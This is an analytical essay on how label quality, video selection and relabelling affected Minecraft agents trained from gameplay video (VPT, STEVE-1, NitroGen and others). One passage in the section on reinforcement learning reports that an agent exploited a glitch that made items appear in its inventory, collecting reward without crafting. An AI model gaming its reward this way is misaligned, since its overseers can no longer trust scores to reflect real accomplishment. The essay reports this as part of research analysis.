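The other 99.7% can still be useful for training. A wrong label doesn't change the video, in which the log still breaks, and on average more than 54 of the 60 labels would be "attack". But random errors could badly affect an agent trained on these labels. Suppose every error is a missed attack. An agent that imitated the labels perfectly would then learn to release the button with a probability of 9.4% at each frame. If it sampled its actions from these probabilities, it would need about 4,000 frames on average, or more than three minutes, to hold the button for 60 frames in a row. It would break the log in three seconds if it always took the most probable action, because it would never release the button.

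The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. The player's hand swings throughout a long press, so the middle should be easy to label. Mistakes are more likely at the start and end, where a label that is a frame early or late does little harm. The IDM may also miss some presses altogether. If it labelled 90.6% of logs perfectly and got every frame of the rest wrong, its accuracy would still be 90.6%.

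The number of logs with clean labels depends on how the errors are grouped as well as on the overall accuracy, and Baker and colleagues don't report the grouping. This matters because a systematic error, such as always marking a press one frame late, doesn't average out as the amount of video grows.

### How good do the labels have to be?

Baker and colleagues tested the effect on clones directly. They trained several IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor play and had each one label the same set of early-game videos, about 3,000 hours in all. Then they trained a new clone from scratch on each set of labels:

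- With less than 10 hours of IDM training data, the resulting clones crafted nothing.
- Crafting tables appeared only from 50 hours.
- Crafting rose quickly up to 100 hours, after which there was little or no further gain.

Because the videos were the same each time, the differences must come from the labels or from chance. Each point is a single training run, but the rise is too consistent to be likely due to chance. The results also suggest that OpenAI could have saved a lot of money. At $20 an hour, 100 hours of play cost $2,000, while the 1,962 hours used to train the best IDM cost about $40,000.

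The levelling-off may mean that the labels had become good enough, or that something else, such as the amount of video, had begun to limit the clones. The test also covers only the first few minutes of the game, so it provides little evidence about later skills such as smelting iron, which would rarely appear in 100 hours of ordinary play used to train an IDM.

It also doesn't show how much better a clone would do with perfect labels. A researcher could test this on contractor recordings, which have true labels, by labeling them with an IDM as well, training one clone on each set of labels, and comparing how the clones play. Baker and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

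Before fine-tuning, clones trained on up to 1,000 hours of contractor play with true labels made no crafting tables. Only clones trained on more than 5,000 hours of web video with pseudo-labels made any. A large amount of imperfectly labelled play therefore worked better than a small amount of correctly labelled play, though the two sources also differ in who was playing and what they were doing.

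### Does the accuracy carry over to web video?

The 90.6% figure applies to contractors who all used OpenAI's recorder, which fixed their graphics settings, including brightness at the game's default, "gloomy". Many players who post videos use a brighter setting. Baker and colleagues randomly varied the brightness, colours and angle of the recordings while training the IDM, which should help it label other people's videos. But they did not measure its accuracy on web video, because no one had recorded those players' true actions.

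Outside researchers can't easily inspect the labels either. The VPT paper doesn't include the labelled web videos in its list of released material.

Web video and contractor play differ in some way that affects a clone. The main VPT clone's loss on contractor play rose after 7 of its 30 passes through the web videos, while its loss on web video kept falling. The rise did not make its play worse, and later versions of it did better after fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues suggest that contractors may play differently from people who post videos, or that the two kinds of video may look different.

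Baker and colleagues found some support for the second explanation by comparing clones of three sizes. The smallest had the highest loss on web video but the lowest on contractor play, and it played best. After fine-tuning on the contractors' house-building recordings, the order reversed and the largest clone played best. The loss on other contractor recordings fell within a few steps of fine-tuning. The researchers think the larger clones had adapted too closely to the look of web video and quickly readjusted, but they don't consider the evidence conclusive. The house recordings also contain contractors' habits and true labels, so the recovery could have come from those instead.

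A third possible explanation, which Baker and colleagues don't discuss, is that the clones gradually learned the IDM's systematic mistakes. This would improve the web loss, which measures agreement with the IDM, and worsen the contractor loss, which measures agreement with what players really pressed. To check this, a researcher could score the same clones on contractor video labelled by the IDM. If the loss no longer rose, label errors would be the likely cause; otherwise, the players or the picture would be more likely.

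### Newer ways to make and check labels

*NitroGen* avoids much of the guesswork by using videos that show a gamepad on screen, where pressed buttons light up. A model reads the button presses and stick positions from this display. Magne and colleagues trained it on 8 million frames onto which they had drawn gamepads in known states. They blanked out the gamepad before training the clone, which could otherwise have read the actions from the display.

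The model got 96% of buttons right and reached an R² of 0.84 for the sticks when tested on play from six games with recorded inputs. The size, transparency and type of the on-screen gamepad were varied to resemble web videos. This test is closer than VPT's to the conditions in which the model has to work, although its videos still weren't taken from the web. Most buttons are up most of the time, so a model could score high on button accuracy even if it missed many presses.

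Some noise would remain even if the model read every gamepad perfectly. The gamepad shown on screen lags slightly behind the player, and players can assign buttons differently, so the same button can make the player jump in one video and attack in another. Magne and colleagues don't test how much these errors affect the clone's play. Their method works only for the small fraction of gameplay videos that show the player's inputs.

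Choi and colleagues use a stricter measure for keys in *D2E*, counting only the moments when a key goes down or comes up, in 50 ms intervals. If a player holds the forward key for 60 frames, and the IDM marks the press one frame late but gets the release right, 59 of the 60 frame labels are correct, or 98%. The *D2E* score is only one out of three, because the missing press and the late press both count as errors. Their 61% for Minecraft therefore doesn't mean that their IDM is worse than OpenAI's. They also trained an IDM on Minecraft alone, which scored 54%, so training on other games seems to help.

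Their tests on Battlefield 6, a shooter outside the training set, show how labels can go wrong on unfamiliar video. The IDM got 48% of key events right. (The paper's text gives 63%, but its results table gives 48%.) The mouse movements it predicted were off in size by a factor of more than three. Giving the IDM a short stretch of play with the true inputs reduced that factor to about 1.1, because it could then work out the player's mouse sensitivity. Web videos don't come with the true inputs. However, a new game is a much bigger change than another person's Minecraft video, so we can't infer from these figures how much less accurate OpenAI's labels were on web videos.

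The Open-P2P project, a successor to *Pixels to Play*, has no accuracy figure for web video either. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) could score their IDM only on the recordings they had trained it on, and they warn that this overstates its accuracy. For web videos, they judged whether sampled labels looked plausible. This can reveal that a running player was labeled as standing still, but probably not that labels are one frame late. They kept the web videos private because they don't own the copyright.

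Yue and colleagues then tested whether the extra data helped. They trained one clone only on their 8,300 hours of recorded play. They trained another first on about ten times as much pseudo-labelled video, then on the same recordings. The second clone had a much lower loss on recorded play, but human judges did not significantly prefer its play. In a simple driving game, both clones took about 38 seconds per lap. Yue and colleagues suspect that unrelated videos taught the second clone movements that don't suit the games in the test. Label errors could also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

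Whether pseudo-labels help may depend on how precise the task is. Choi and colleagues pseudo-labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay and used it to prepare a model for controlling robots. Adding these videos to gameplay with recorded human actions lowered success at handling objects in simulation from 96.6% to 92.2%, but raised success at navigation from 75.3% to 83.3%. They attribute the drop to object handling's need for precise human examples. This fits the idea that small label errors hurt most when small movements matter, as they do in Minecraft's inventory. But the added videos also changed what the model saw, so label errors may not explain the drop. On a real robot arm, the model succeeded in 80% of attempts with or without the added videos.

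## What did choosing which videos to train on change?

Before labeling any web video, Baker and colleagues filtered about 270,000 hours down to about 70,000, or 26%. They wanted video that looked like the game their agent would play, which meant a single player on a computer, with the standard graphics, in survival mode. In this mode, players start with nothing and have to gather or craft everything.

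### From 270,000 hours to 70,000

The selection had four steps:

1. Search the web with terms such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and "minecraft gameplay no webcam".
2. Reject videos whose title or description contains a banned term. The list covers games consoles, the phone edition, multiplayer games, time-lapses, animations and installation guides, among other things. About 270,000 hours remained.
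3. Run an image classifier on 3 frames per second, and keep only videos in which at least 80% of these frames count as clean.
4. Smooth the results over seven neighbouring frames, then cut out every clean stretch that lasts at least 5 seconds.

A clean frame shows survival mode without a channel logo, subscribe button, player's face or anything else laid over the game. Baker and colleagues had five online workers sort frames into three groups to train the classifier. The workers could recognise survival mode by the rows of hearts and drumsticks at the bottom of the screen. Of the 8,800 training frames, 2,200 were clean, 2,200 showed survival mode with something on top, and 4,400 showed anything else. The labelling cost about $320. Baker and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy.

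The smoothing replaces each frame's result with the majority among its neighbours, so up to three misjudged frames in a row (one second) don't interrupt a clean stretch. It also lets through a logo that appears for only a second.

The 80% rule is stricter. An hour-long video with 15 minutes of something else is only 75% clean, so the rule discards the other 45 minutes too. It also excludes every video by a player who always shows their face in a corner of the screen.

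### What a single frame can't show

The classifier processed one frame at a time, so it could detect a logo but not bad play. A player who stands in front of a tree and explains the game for a minute produces 180 clean frames. Deleting null actions later removes some of these frames, but not those in which the player moves the view while talking.

The filter also could not detect off-task play, because nobody had given these players a task. An hour of decorating a house counted the same as an hour of mining for diamonds.

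The search terms may have influenced what the agent learned more than the classifier did. Of the 29 terms Baker and colleagues list, 15 ask for guides, tutorials or beginners' play, and another 10 ask for a new world or a first episode. A search "for beginners" can find videos by novices or by experienced players teaching them. The teachers know what to do, but they stop to talk and may demonstrate a step slowly or more than once. Nobody has published what share of the videos came from each group.

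Searching for first episodes yields more footage of the early game. This suits an agent that starts in a new world but leaves fewer examples of later skills such as smelting iron. The resulting clone got no further than a crafting table and some sticks, which is consistent with that shortage, though there are many other possible reasons.

*NitroGen*'s videos, by contrast, probably skew toward skilled players. They show the player's gamepad on screen, a practice that Magne and colleagues say began with speedrunners, who race to finish games. Casual players have since adopted it, though, and the researchers tried to include a range of skill levels.

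### Would the rejected videos have done any harm?

Baker and colleagues did not train a clone on unfiltered video for comparison, so we don't know whether removing 200,000 hours of video made the agent better, worse or neither. They filtered to keep things simple and to save computing power. They expected that a large enough model, with enough data and computing power, would still play well in a clean game after training on both clean and unclean video.

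The nearest evidence comes from *NitroGen*, whose training videos include livestream chats, subscribe prompts and progress trackers. Its agent still completed some tasks in a range of games without extra training. Magne and colleagues also left one game out of the training data, then fine-tuned the agent on it. On average, the agent completed 10% more of the tasks than an identical network trained only on that game. With 30 hours of the new game, the advantage reached 52% on one type of task.

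So a model can learn something useful from cluttered video. But no clone was trained on clean video here either, so it is unknown how much the clutter hurt training.

Yue and colleagues used vision-language models, which process images and text together, to search whole videos and remove scenes that weren't gameplay. A model that processes a whole scene could in principle also detect when a player is only talking. The researchers give no figure for how much the filtering contributed.

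### Two narrower datasets

Baker and colleagues next fine-tuned their clone on two smaller datasets, both aimed at the first minutes of a new world.

The first dataset contains about 3,000 hours of web video. The researchers searched the text accompanying their clean videos for phrases such as "episode 1", "new world" and "from scratch", and kept the first five minutes of each matching video. The word "start" alone counted as a match, so a video about starting a farm in an old world could also be included.

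The second contains about 420 hours of contractors building houses, and cost about $8,000. The clone changed as follows:

| | Early-game video | House building |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 3,000 hours | about 420 hours |
| Action labels | predicted by the IDM | recorded |
| Logs collected | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| Planks made | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Crafting tables made | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
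| All crafting | 5.5 times as much | 59 times as much |
| New behaviour | none | wooden and stone tools |

The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, on which the clone had trained for 30 passes. Fine-tuning on them added no new videos and only changed the proportions of the training data. This fine-tuning is the project's clearest test of how video selection affects training, because the videos and labels came from the same source as before.

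The gain looks smaller in absolute terms, because the clone still made only about one crafting table every two hours. Baker and colleagues didn't fine-tune a clone on 3,000 randomly chosen hours of video, so part of the gain could come from the extra training. The extra training seems unlikely to explain much, since the original clone's play had stopped improving a third of the way through its training.

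Hafner and colleagues, an outside group, also found that the early-game clone significantly outperformed the original, so they used it as a baseline for their own agent. The clone made sticks in 53% of their 1,000 test episodes, each an hour long.

Training on the house-building recordings had a much larger effect with a seventh of the hours, but we can't attribute this to the narrower task alone. The recordings were new to the clone, had true action labels and came from nearly the same version of the game that the researchers used for testing. They also included early crafting, since many contractors began by making tools.

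The clone mostly learned this opening routine, not how to build a house. OpenAI's summary of the project mentions only occasional "rudimentary shelter construction".

### Trial and error reversed the order

The house-building clone played better after fine-tuning, but it was the worse starting point for reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. In a preliminary experiment, the agent that started from the house-building clone led at first, but the one that started from the early-game clone overtook it after 800,000 episodes and ended with a slightly higher reward. The second agent was also more likely to smelt iron, so the researchers used the early-game clone as the starting point for their main experiment.

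The main experiment compared three starting points:

- An untrained network earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.
- The original clone, without the early-game step, reached a reward of about 13. It learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces but not to smelt the ore.
- The early-game clone reached 25, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes.

The rewards for individual items show how much smelting matters. An agent that never smelts iron can earn a reward of at most 16, and one that collects everything up to an iron pickaxe can earn 24. An agent can therefore average 25 only if it sometimes collects diamonds.

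The main experiment didn't include an agent based on house building, so we don't know what it would have scored. The preliminary experiment used a learning rate three times as high and a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting clone. It also didn't give higher rewards for later items. Each result comes from one run, so a "slightly higher" reward is weak evidence that one dataset is better than the other.

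The reversal has a plausible explanation, though. Reinforcement learning can only reward an agent for things it does at least occasionally. People building a simple house have little reason to smelt iron, so training on their videos may make an agent that rarely smelts iron do so even less. The penalty for drifting then keeps the agent close to the house-builders' habits.

Players rarely get to iron in the first five minutes either. But fine-tuning on early-game video changed the clone much less, so it may have kept more of what it had learned from later play. Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

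The original clone was trained on the broadest data but reached only about half the reward of the early-game clone, so more varied data isn't always better. Baker and colleagues suggested that the original clone was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. One of them, Jeff Clune, also worked on VPT. They describe a glitch that makes an item appear in the inventory without the agent crafting it. The agent that started from the original clone learned to collect rewards this way, while the one that started from the early-game clone did not. The VPT researchers suspected that training on the first few minutes of play had given the early-game clone a stronger habit of crafting properly.

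If this is right, some of the gap between 13 and 25 comes from a faulty reward, and the early-game videos helped by steering the agent away from that reward. But the two accounts don't fully agree. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent failed to learn even the steps that lead to a pickaxe, while in the 2022 results it mined iron ore, which normally requires a stone pickaxe.

### Model size and the look of the videos

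Fine-tuning on house building also reversed the ranking of models by size. The smallest of the three clones went from best to worst, so a team that compared sizes only before fine-tuning would have picked the wrong model.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the largest model was trained on the web videos for 30 passes and the others for 15. But the extra passes don't seem to have hurt, because later versions of the largest model did better after fine-tuning.

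The brightness settings complicate Baker and colleagues' explanation that the larger clones had adapted too closely to the look of web video. The contractors recorded at the game's default brightness, but the test game used a brighter setting that is common in web videos. The web videos were probably closer to the test game in brightness, so the contractors' recordings must have helped through some other visual feature or through the way the contractors played.

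In another experiment, the large, varied collection seemed to help mainly after fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues trained clones on between 1 and 70,000 hours of data, then fine-tuned each on house building. The clone trained on the full collection made crafting tables and wooden tools orders of magnitude more often, and it was the only one to make stone tools.

But the clone trained on the most data was also much larger, with 500 million weights compared with 71 million for each of the others. The stone tools may therefore be due as much to the model's size as to the number of videos.

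### Later tests of selection

Hafner and colleagues trained a clone from scratch on only the parts of the contractor recordings where the player achieves one of 20 goals, such as obtaining a particular item. It played better than the early-game VPT clone. Their dataset has 2,541 hours, about 1/28 of the 70,000 hours that VPT trained on. They describe it as 100 times smaller because they compare it with the 270,000 hours OpenAI found.

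This doesn't show how much the selection itself helped, because their clone also had true action labels and a more modern network, and was trained to predict several actions ahead. They don't report results for the same clone trained on unselected play.

*Game2Player* does compare selected and unselected data, although its recordings come from AI players in web games. One type of player is a separate program written for each game, and the other is a vision-language model that chooses actions from screenshots. The software measures progress throughout each attempt, and *Game2Player* uses these measurements to draw more training examples from the last few actions before each advance. It draws fewer from the ends of failed attempts, from repeated actions that achieved nothing, and from games with a lot of data.

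They trained models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, and measured average progress on 50 games they had held back and on GameWorld, a separate set of 34 games:

| Training data | Held-back games, 4B | Held-back games, 9B | GameWorld, 4B | GameWorld, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players, drawn evenly | 20.9% | 23.9% | 33.5% | 31.1% |
| Both players, weighted by progress | 23.4% | 28.6% | 34.9% | 33.9% |
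| Program only | 17.3% | 20.1% | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Vision-language model only | 25.1% | 25.6% | 35.5% | 35.0% |

Weighting improved all four results. When the same models were tested repeatedly, their progress had a standard deviation of up to 2.5 points, so most of the individual gains could be due to chance. The larger model's gain of 4.7 points on the held-back games is less likely to be.

Mixing the two players' videos had less consistent effects. On the held-back games, it helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one, which fits Baker and colleagues' expectation that large models can handle messier data. On GameWorld, however, models of both sizes did worse with the mixture than with either player's videos alone.

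A test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, suggests that the length of a pause can help decide whether to keep it. Half of the recorded actions were null, many of them while the character slept. *CrafterDojo* (2025) deleted the sleeping and idle runs shorter than 20 steps, but kept longer waits because some had a purpose, such as standing beside a stone to block arrows. This filtering raised the clone's score from 95.5 to 97.7.

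The Crafter rule is almost the opposite of the one Baker and colleagues recommend for future work in Minecraft, which is to delete longer idle periods and keep the shortest. Both rules worked better than deleting nothing, but a long pause in Crafter is often a tactic, while a Minecraft player who pauses for a long time may have stepped away from the game.

Developers also disagree about whether to keep clumsy or aimless play. *Lumine* kept players' wandering and confused actions because its developers believe these cover unusual situations and make the agent more robust. *Optimus-2* used an existing agent to generate Minecraft recordings and kept only successful attempts of two minutes or less. This removes failures, but also slow successes, including some in which the agent makes a mistake and recovers.

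## What did new labels on old recordings change?

Deleting a recording because the player failed at the task also deletes whatever the player did well. The FindCave player who made stone tools never looked for a cave, but the recording is still a good example of making stone tools. Relabelling keeps such a recording and attaches new information to it, usually a goal, so the network can learn to make stone tools when someone asks for them.

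### Players' speech as the label

Many players talk while they record, and some announce what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues tried using this speech as a goal. About 17,000 hours of their web video had closed captions. They cut these videos into 30-second chunks and labeled every frame in a chunk with all of that chunk's captions, plus the line before and the line after. They then fine-tuned a mid-sized VPT clone on the labeled video.

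The researchers tested seven prompts, such as "I'm going to collect seeds", in 1,000 five-minute episodes each. The agent collected more seeds, wood or dirt when prompted to do so, and it travelled farther when prompted to explore or find water. But they couldn't get it to pick flowers or hunt animals. When it had the materials for a stone pickaxe and was prompted to make a wooden one, it often made the stone one. After watching the episodes with the house-building prompt, they weren't convinced that the prompt made any difference. They judged the steering too weak to be useful in practice.

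The crude labels may partly explain the pickaxe failure. A chunk contains 600 frames, and a player who mentions chopping trees may spend most of them walking, or may also talk about something unrelated to the game, such as thanking subscribers. Baker and colleagues don't report how often the speech matched the play. They offer another explanation, that players craft things in such a regular order that the agent mostly followed it. Using a label that rarely changes what comes next also barely lowers the loss, so training does little to make the network use it.

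### A later moment as the goal

Hindsight relabelling needs no speech, because it takes the goal from the recording itself. Whatever the player had reached a few seconds later becomes the goal for the frames before it. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023), in *STEVE-1*, used this to turn VPT into an agent that follows short instructions. They described each goal with MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. It turns 16 frames of video, or a piece of text, into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to clips and texts that match. The method works as follows:

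1. Start at the first frame of a stretch of play.
2. Jump ahead by a random number of frames between 15 and 200, which is at most ten seconds.
3. Describe the 16 frames at that point with MineCLIP, and make this the goal for every frame since the last jump.
4. Repeat to the end of the stretch.
5. Train VPT further to predict the player's actions from the images and the goals. Hide the goal 10% of the time, so that the network also learns what players do in general.

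Suppose a player who is meant to build a house wanders about for 20 seconds, and the random jumps are 120, 90 and 190 frames long:

| Frames | What the player does | Goal attached to these frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1–120 | Walks across a field | Standing at a river |
| 121–210 | Jumps in and swims | Being in the water |
| 211–400 | Climbs out, finds a tree and chops it | A log breaking |

This gives the agent three usable examples, though none of them shows house-building. The player reached each of these goals, but not necessarily on purpose. For example, the player probably swam only because the river was in the way.

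Lifshitz and colleagues used 54 million frames. OpenAI had asked contractors to build houses or make a diamond pickaxe, and 39 million of the frames came from their recordings. VPT agents generated the rest. The researchers made the agents' play more erratic, by switching between agents at random and spinning them round, to get more examples of an agent suddenly changing what it was doing.

To accept written instructions, STEVE-1 also needs a small network that translates text into the description of a matching clip. For this network, the researchers labelled 2,000 clips by hand, totalling 27 minutes of play, and used MineCLIP to find another 50,000 text-clip pairs automatically.

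They compared STEVE-1 with a VPT clone that received no instruction, and with the published results of the clone trained on captions. The last column divides the first by the second:

| | STEVE-1 against VPT without instructions | STEVE-1 against VPT with captions | Implied: captions against no instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 times | 3.3 times | 23 times |
| Seeds collected | 22 times | 8.1 times | 2.7 times |
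| Wood collected | 4.9 times | 4.4 times | 1.1 times |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |

The captioned clone had five minutes per episode and the others had two and a half, so its lead in the last column is overstated. On the other hand, the clone without instructions had already received extra training on early-game video, which includes a lot of wood-chopping.

The factor of 75 for dirt is high mainly because an agent without instructions collects very little of it. STEVE-1 averaged 26.7 blocks per episode with its best prompt. If the factor is based on that prompt, the uninstructed clone averaged about 0.4. Most players want wood early in the game, so the factor of 4.9 for wood is a better guide to what relabelling added. Each prompt was tested in only ten episodes, and the wording mattered a lot. The short prompt "get dirt" produced 9.2 blocks instead of 26.7.

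Relabelling mostly let a model that started from VPT use its existing skills on request. A network trained on the same relabelled data without starting from VPT could dig up dirt but couldn't find and chop down trees.

### Making the agent use its goal

Even after this training, the agent often ignored its goal and did what players usually do. Lifshitz and colleagues corrected this with guidance, a technique from image generation. The network scores each action twice, once with the goal and once without, and the two scores are combined:

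score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

Suppose the only options are chopping and walking on, and the network gives chopping a probability of 10% without the goal and 20% with it. Guidance amplifies this difference. With λ = 6, which the researchers used for text prompts, the probability of chopping rises to 97%.

Guidance increased the amount of dirt STEVE-1 collected by a factor of 7.5 and the amount of wood by a factor of 15. With guidance, STEVE-1 collected 4.9 times as much wood as VPT did without instructions. The two comparisons may not use the same prompts, but they suggest that without guidance STEVE-1 would have collected less wood than uninstructed VPT, despite its training on the new labels.

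### When the goal is misleading

The goals also introduced errors. STEVE-1 could take a video clip as its goal instead of text, and when the clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. This fits the training data, where frames with such a goal end with the block still whole. Many of the clips that MineCLIP had matched to texts were of this kind, so the researchers moved each match eight frames later, when the block was more likely to have broken.

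Goals can also be too broad. Shown a video of someone punching a cow, STEVE-1 may punch whichever animal is nearest.

Raising the maximum jump beyond about 200 frames made the agent worse, even though more distant goals might seem to help with longer tasks. A player's current action has less to do with a goal that is further away. STEVE-1 therefore can't build a house from a single instruction. It almost never succeeded when the researchers asked it to build a tower, but it succeeded half the time when they first asked it to gather dirt.

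### Cutting recordings where the activity changes

Random jumps often end in the middle of an activity. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, tried to find the moments when a player switches to something else. They reasoned that a player's next action is easy to predict during one activity and hard to predict at a switch. They ran a VPT clone over each recording and made a cut at frame t if

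ℓₜ − average of ℓ since the last cut > 18

where ℓₜ is the clone's loss at that frame. After each cut, the clone's memory is wiped and the process starts again.

Crafting follows smoothly from what came before, so this test often misses it. Deng and colleagues therefore also used the game's event log to add cuts after the last of a series of identical events. If a player mines several logs and then crafts a table, the cut comes after the player mines the last log.

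The clone may also fail to predict an action because the player misclicked or has unusual habits, rather than because the activity changed. The researchers found that the method became unstable in fights, where it often produced many short fragments.

They cut about 1,000 hours of contractor play into 130,000 segments and used these to retrain two agents, STEVE-1 and GROOT. *GROOT* (2023) describes an agent that learns from video without any text and takes a clip as its goal. Its developers found that its behaviour depended heavily on which clip they chose, and suspected that the goals it had learned did not quite match what people intend when they give it a clip.

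Deng and colleagues report average improvements of 63.7% for GROOT and 52.1% for STEVE-1. These are averages of relative gains, in which a rise from 19% to 44% counts as a 132% improvement. In absolute terms, GROOT's average success rate rose from 53% to 70% on the nine tasks for which it has one, and STEVE-1's rose from 41% to 54% on all twelve tasks.

We can't credit all of STEVE-1's improvement to better cuts. The researchers also replaced its recordings of house-building and diamond-hunting with early-game play, which suits the test tasks better. They kept its limit of 200 frames per segment, too. If the 130,000 segments cover all 68 million frames of the recordings, they average 523 frames, so many had to be cut again. Staying within the limit would take at least 340,000 segments, so over 60% of the final cuts would depend only on length and not on the player's activity.

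The tests on GROOT are more informative, because the researchers tried each kind of cut separately:

| Task | Original, fixed length | Event log only | Prediction loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook food | 21% | 33% | 44% | 30% |
| Hunt sheep | 26% | 52% | 54% | 54% |
| Place torches | 97% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| Use a boat | 71% | 97% | 72% | 93% |
| Collect seagrass | 34% | 65% | 63% | 51% |
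| Chop wood in a forest | 76% | 92% | 95% | 90% |
| Find and chop wood from a plain | 19% | 47% | 48% | 44% |

With about 100 attempts per task, differences of up to about 14 points could be due to chance, but both kinds of cut clearly beat fixed lengths on the sheep, seagrass and wood tasks. The retrained agents were also trained with different settings from the original, which may have helped them. Combining the two kinds of cut lowered the results on cooking and seagrass. The researchers think the two methods sometimes marked the same switch a few frames apart, leaving a meaningless fragment between the marks.

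The gains varied more on long tasks, where a language model planned the steps and the retrained STEVE-1 carried them out. The success rate for obtaining food rose from 39% to 62%, but the rate for items that need diamonds rose only from 8% to 10%.

Success rates test the cuts only indirectly. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) allows a more direct check because its data include labels for the skill being used. The data consist of 500 episodes in which a VPT agent collects two blocks of stone, labelled using either 44 skills or a coarser set of 14. The agent wanders and repeats itself much as people do. However, every episode ends in success, so the data don't show how a method would handle a player who abandons the task.

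### Captions written by a model

A segment still needs a description if people are to ask for it in words. Ryu and colleagues had a vision-language model caption 58,121 contractor recordings. It worked in three steps:

1. Watch overlapping windows of 8, 24 and 64 seconds, plus short windows around notable moments, and list what the player visibly does. The prompt forbade any guesses about purpose.
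2. Rewrite each item as an instruction that a coach could have given just beforehand.
3. Divide the whole recording into one to eight tasks and infer the purpose of each. Do this five times with different random seeds.

This produced about 28 million captions. The first two steps work well for off-task play because the captions don't depend on what the contractor was supposed to be doing. The third step reintroduces guesses about intention. Running it five times gives several interpretations of the same recording but doesn't show which one is right.

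The researchers removed captions that were empty or had impossible times, but they did not filter for accuracy. They acknowledge that the captioning model lacked sufficient knowledge of Minecraft, so they used the recorded actions and game events to direct it to moments such as attacks and opened menus.

For the diamond task, the researchers took the labels from the game's logs instead. When an item appeared in the inventory, they labelled the activity that led to it with that item as the goal. For a mined block, that activity is the last run of attacks before the block breaks, so any wandering beforehand has no label. The labels cover 403 of the 2,212 hours, including 153 hours of players getting cobblestone and only 9.5 of them getting diamonds. The researchers sampled each goal in proportion to the fourth root of its hours, so the model trained on cobblestone only twice as often as on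 diamonds, instead of 16 times.

Their agent, Mirror, also followed text prompts in two unfamiliar worlds. On ten short tasks, the version trained with recorded actions succeeded in 71% of attempts, and a clone that also received text succeeded in 3%. Since both had text, the gap must come largely from something else, such as Mirror's video model. No version was trained without captions, so their contribution is unknown. Mirror dug and climbed reliably but lit up a cave in only 20% of attempts. It also needed guidance, because without it the video model often stopped pursuing a goal after repeated failures.

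### Preferences made by rule

A label can also rank one piece of play above another. Usually a person watches two clips and picks the better one. A reward model learns to give the preferred clip a higher score, and the agent then trains to raise its own score. In the 2021 BASALT contest, team NotYourRL had no time to collect human judgements. According to Shah and colleagues, it had a program choose by three rules:

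- a clip of a human beats a clip of the agent;
- a clip of the agent beats a clip of random actions;
- a clip from later in an episode beats an earlier one.

The reward model scored the preferred clip higher over 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its scores did not visibly improve the agent. The team left the reward model out and submitted a network trained only by imitation, which came third.

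An accuracy of 80% may be very weak evidence that the reward model learned the tasks. Suppose each rule supplies a third of the pairs. A model that can tell human, agent and random movement apart gets the pairs from the first two rules right. If it guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 83%, although it has learned nothing about caves or waterfalls. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. A breakdown of accuracy by rule would show whether the model had learned more than these movement differences, but they don't give one.

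The third rule works only if players make progress until the end, so it fails when they drift off task. Suppose a player spends the second minute of a three-minute episode in a cave and then wanders around outside. The rule ranks the cave clips above clips from the first minute but below clips from the third. Both pairings are equally common, so on balance the reward model learns nothing about caves. If the player had visited the cave in the first minute, the rule would always rank the wandering higher.

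The first rule has a similar fault, because it ranks a person who never looks for a cave above an agent that finds one. Shah and colleagues expect that real human judgements would have worked better, but they did not test this.

### Keeping only the movement

KAIROS, the winning team that year, removed labels because its navigator learned only from the players' movements. A player who never finishes the animal pen can still show how to get around a village. But a player who stands still to place a fence then looks idle, unless those frames are also removed.

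Scripts did the rest of the work, guided by the team's image classifier. Goecks and colleagues had their seven judges compare the full agent with a version that moved at random and a plain clone, as well as with the human demonstrations, in 268 comparisons. The ratings have uncertainties of between 1.2 and 2.5 points:

| | All tasks | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
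| Human demonstrations | 32.6 | 32.9 | 24.4 | 33.9 | 39.1 |
| Scripts with trained navigator | 25.5 | 25.1 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| Scripts with random movement | 24.2 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Plain clone | 20.3 | 24.3 | 15.2 | 21.9 | 19.8 |

The trained navigator scored 1.3 points higher overall than random movement, a difference that could be chance. The version that moved at random was already 3.9 points ahead of the plain clone, so most of the navigator's lead over the clone came from the scripts and the classifier. The researchers did not train a navigator on the full set of actions, so the effect of removing some is unknown. On the cave task, which is almost all movement, the three agents scored within a point of each other.
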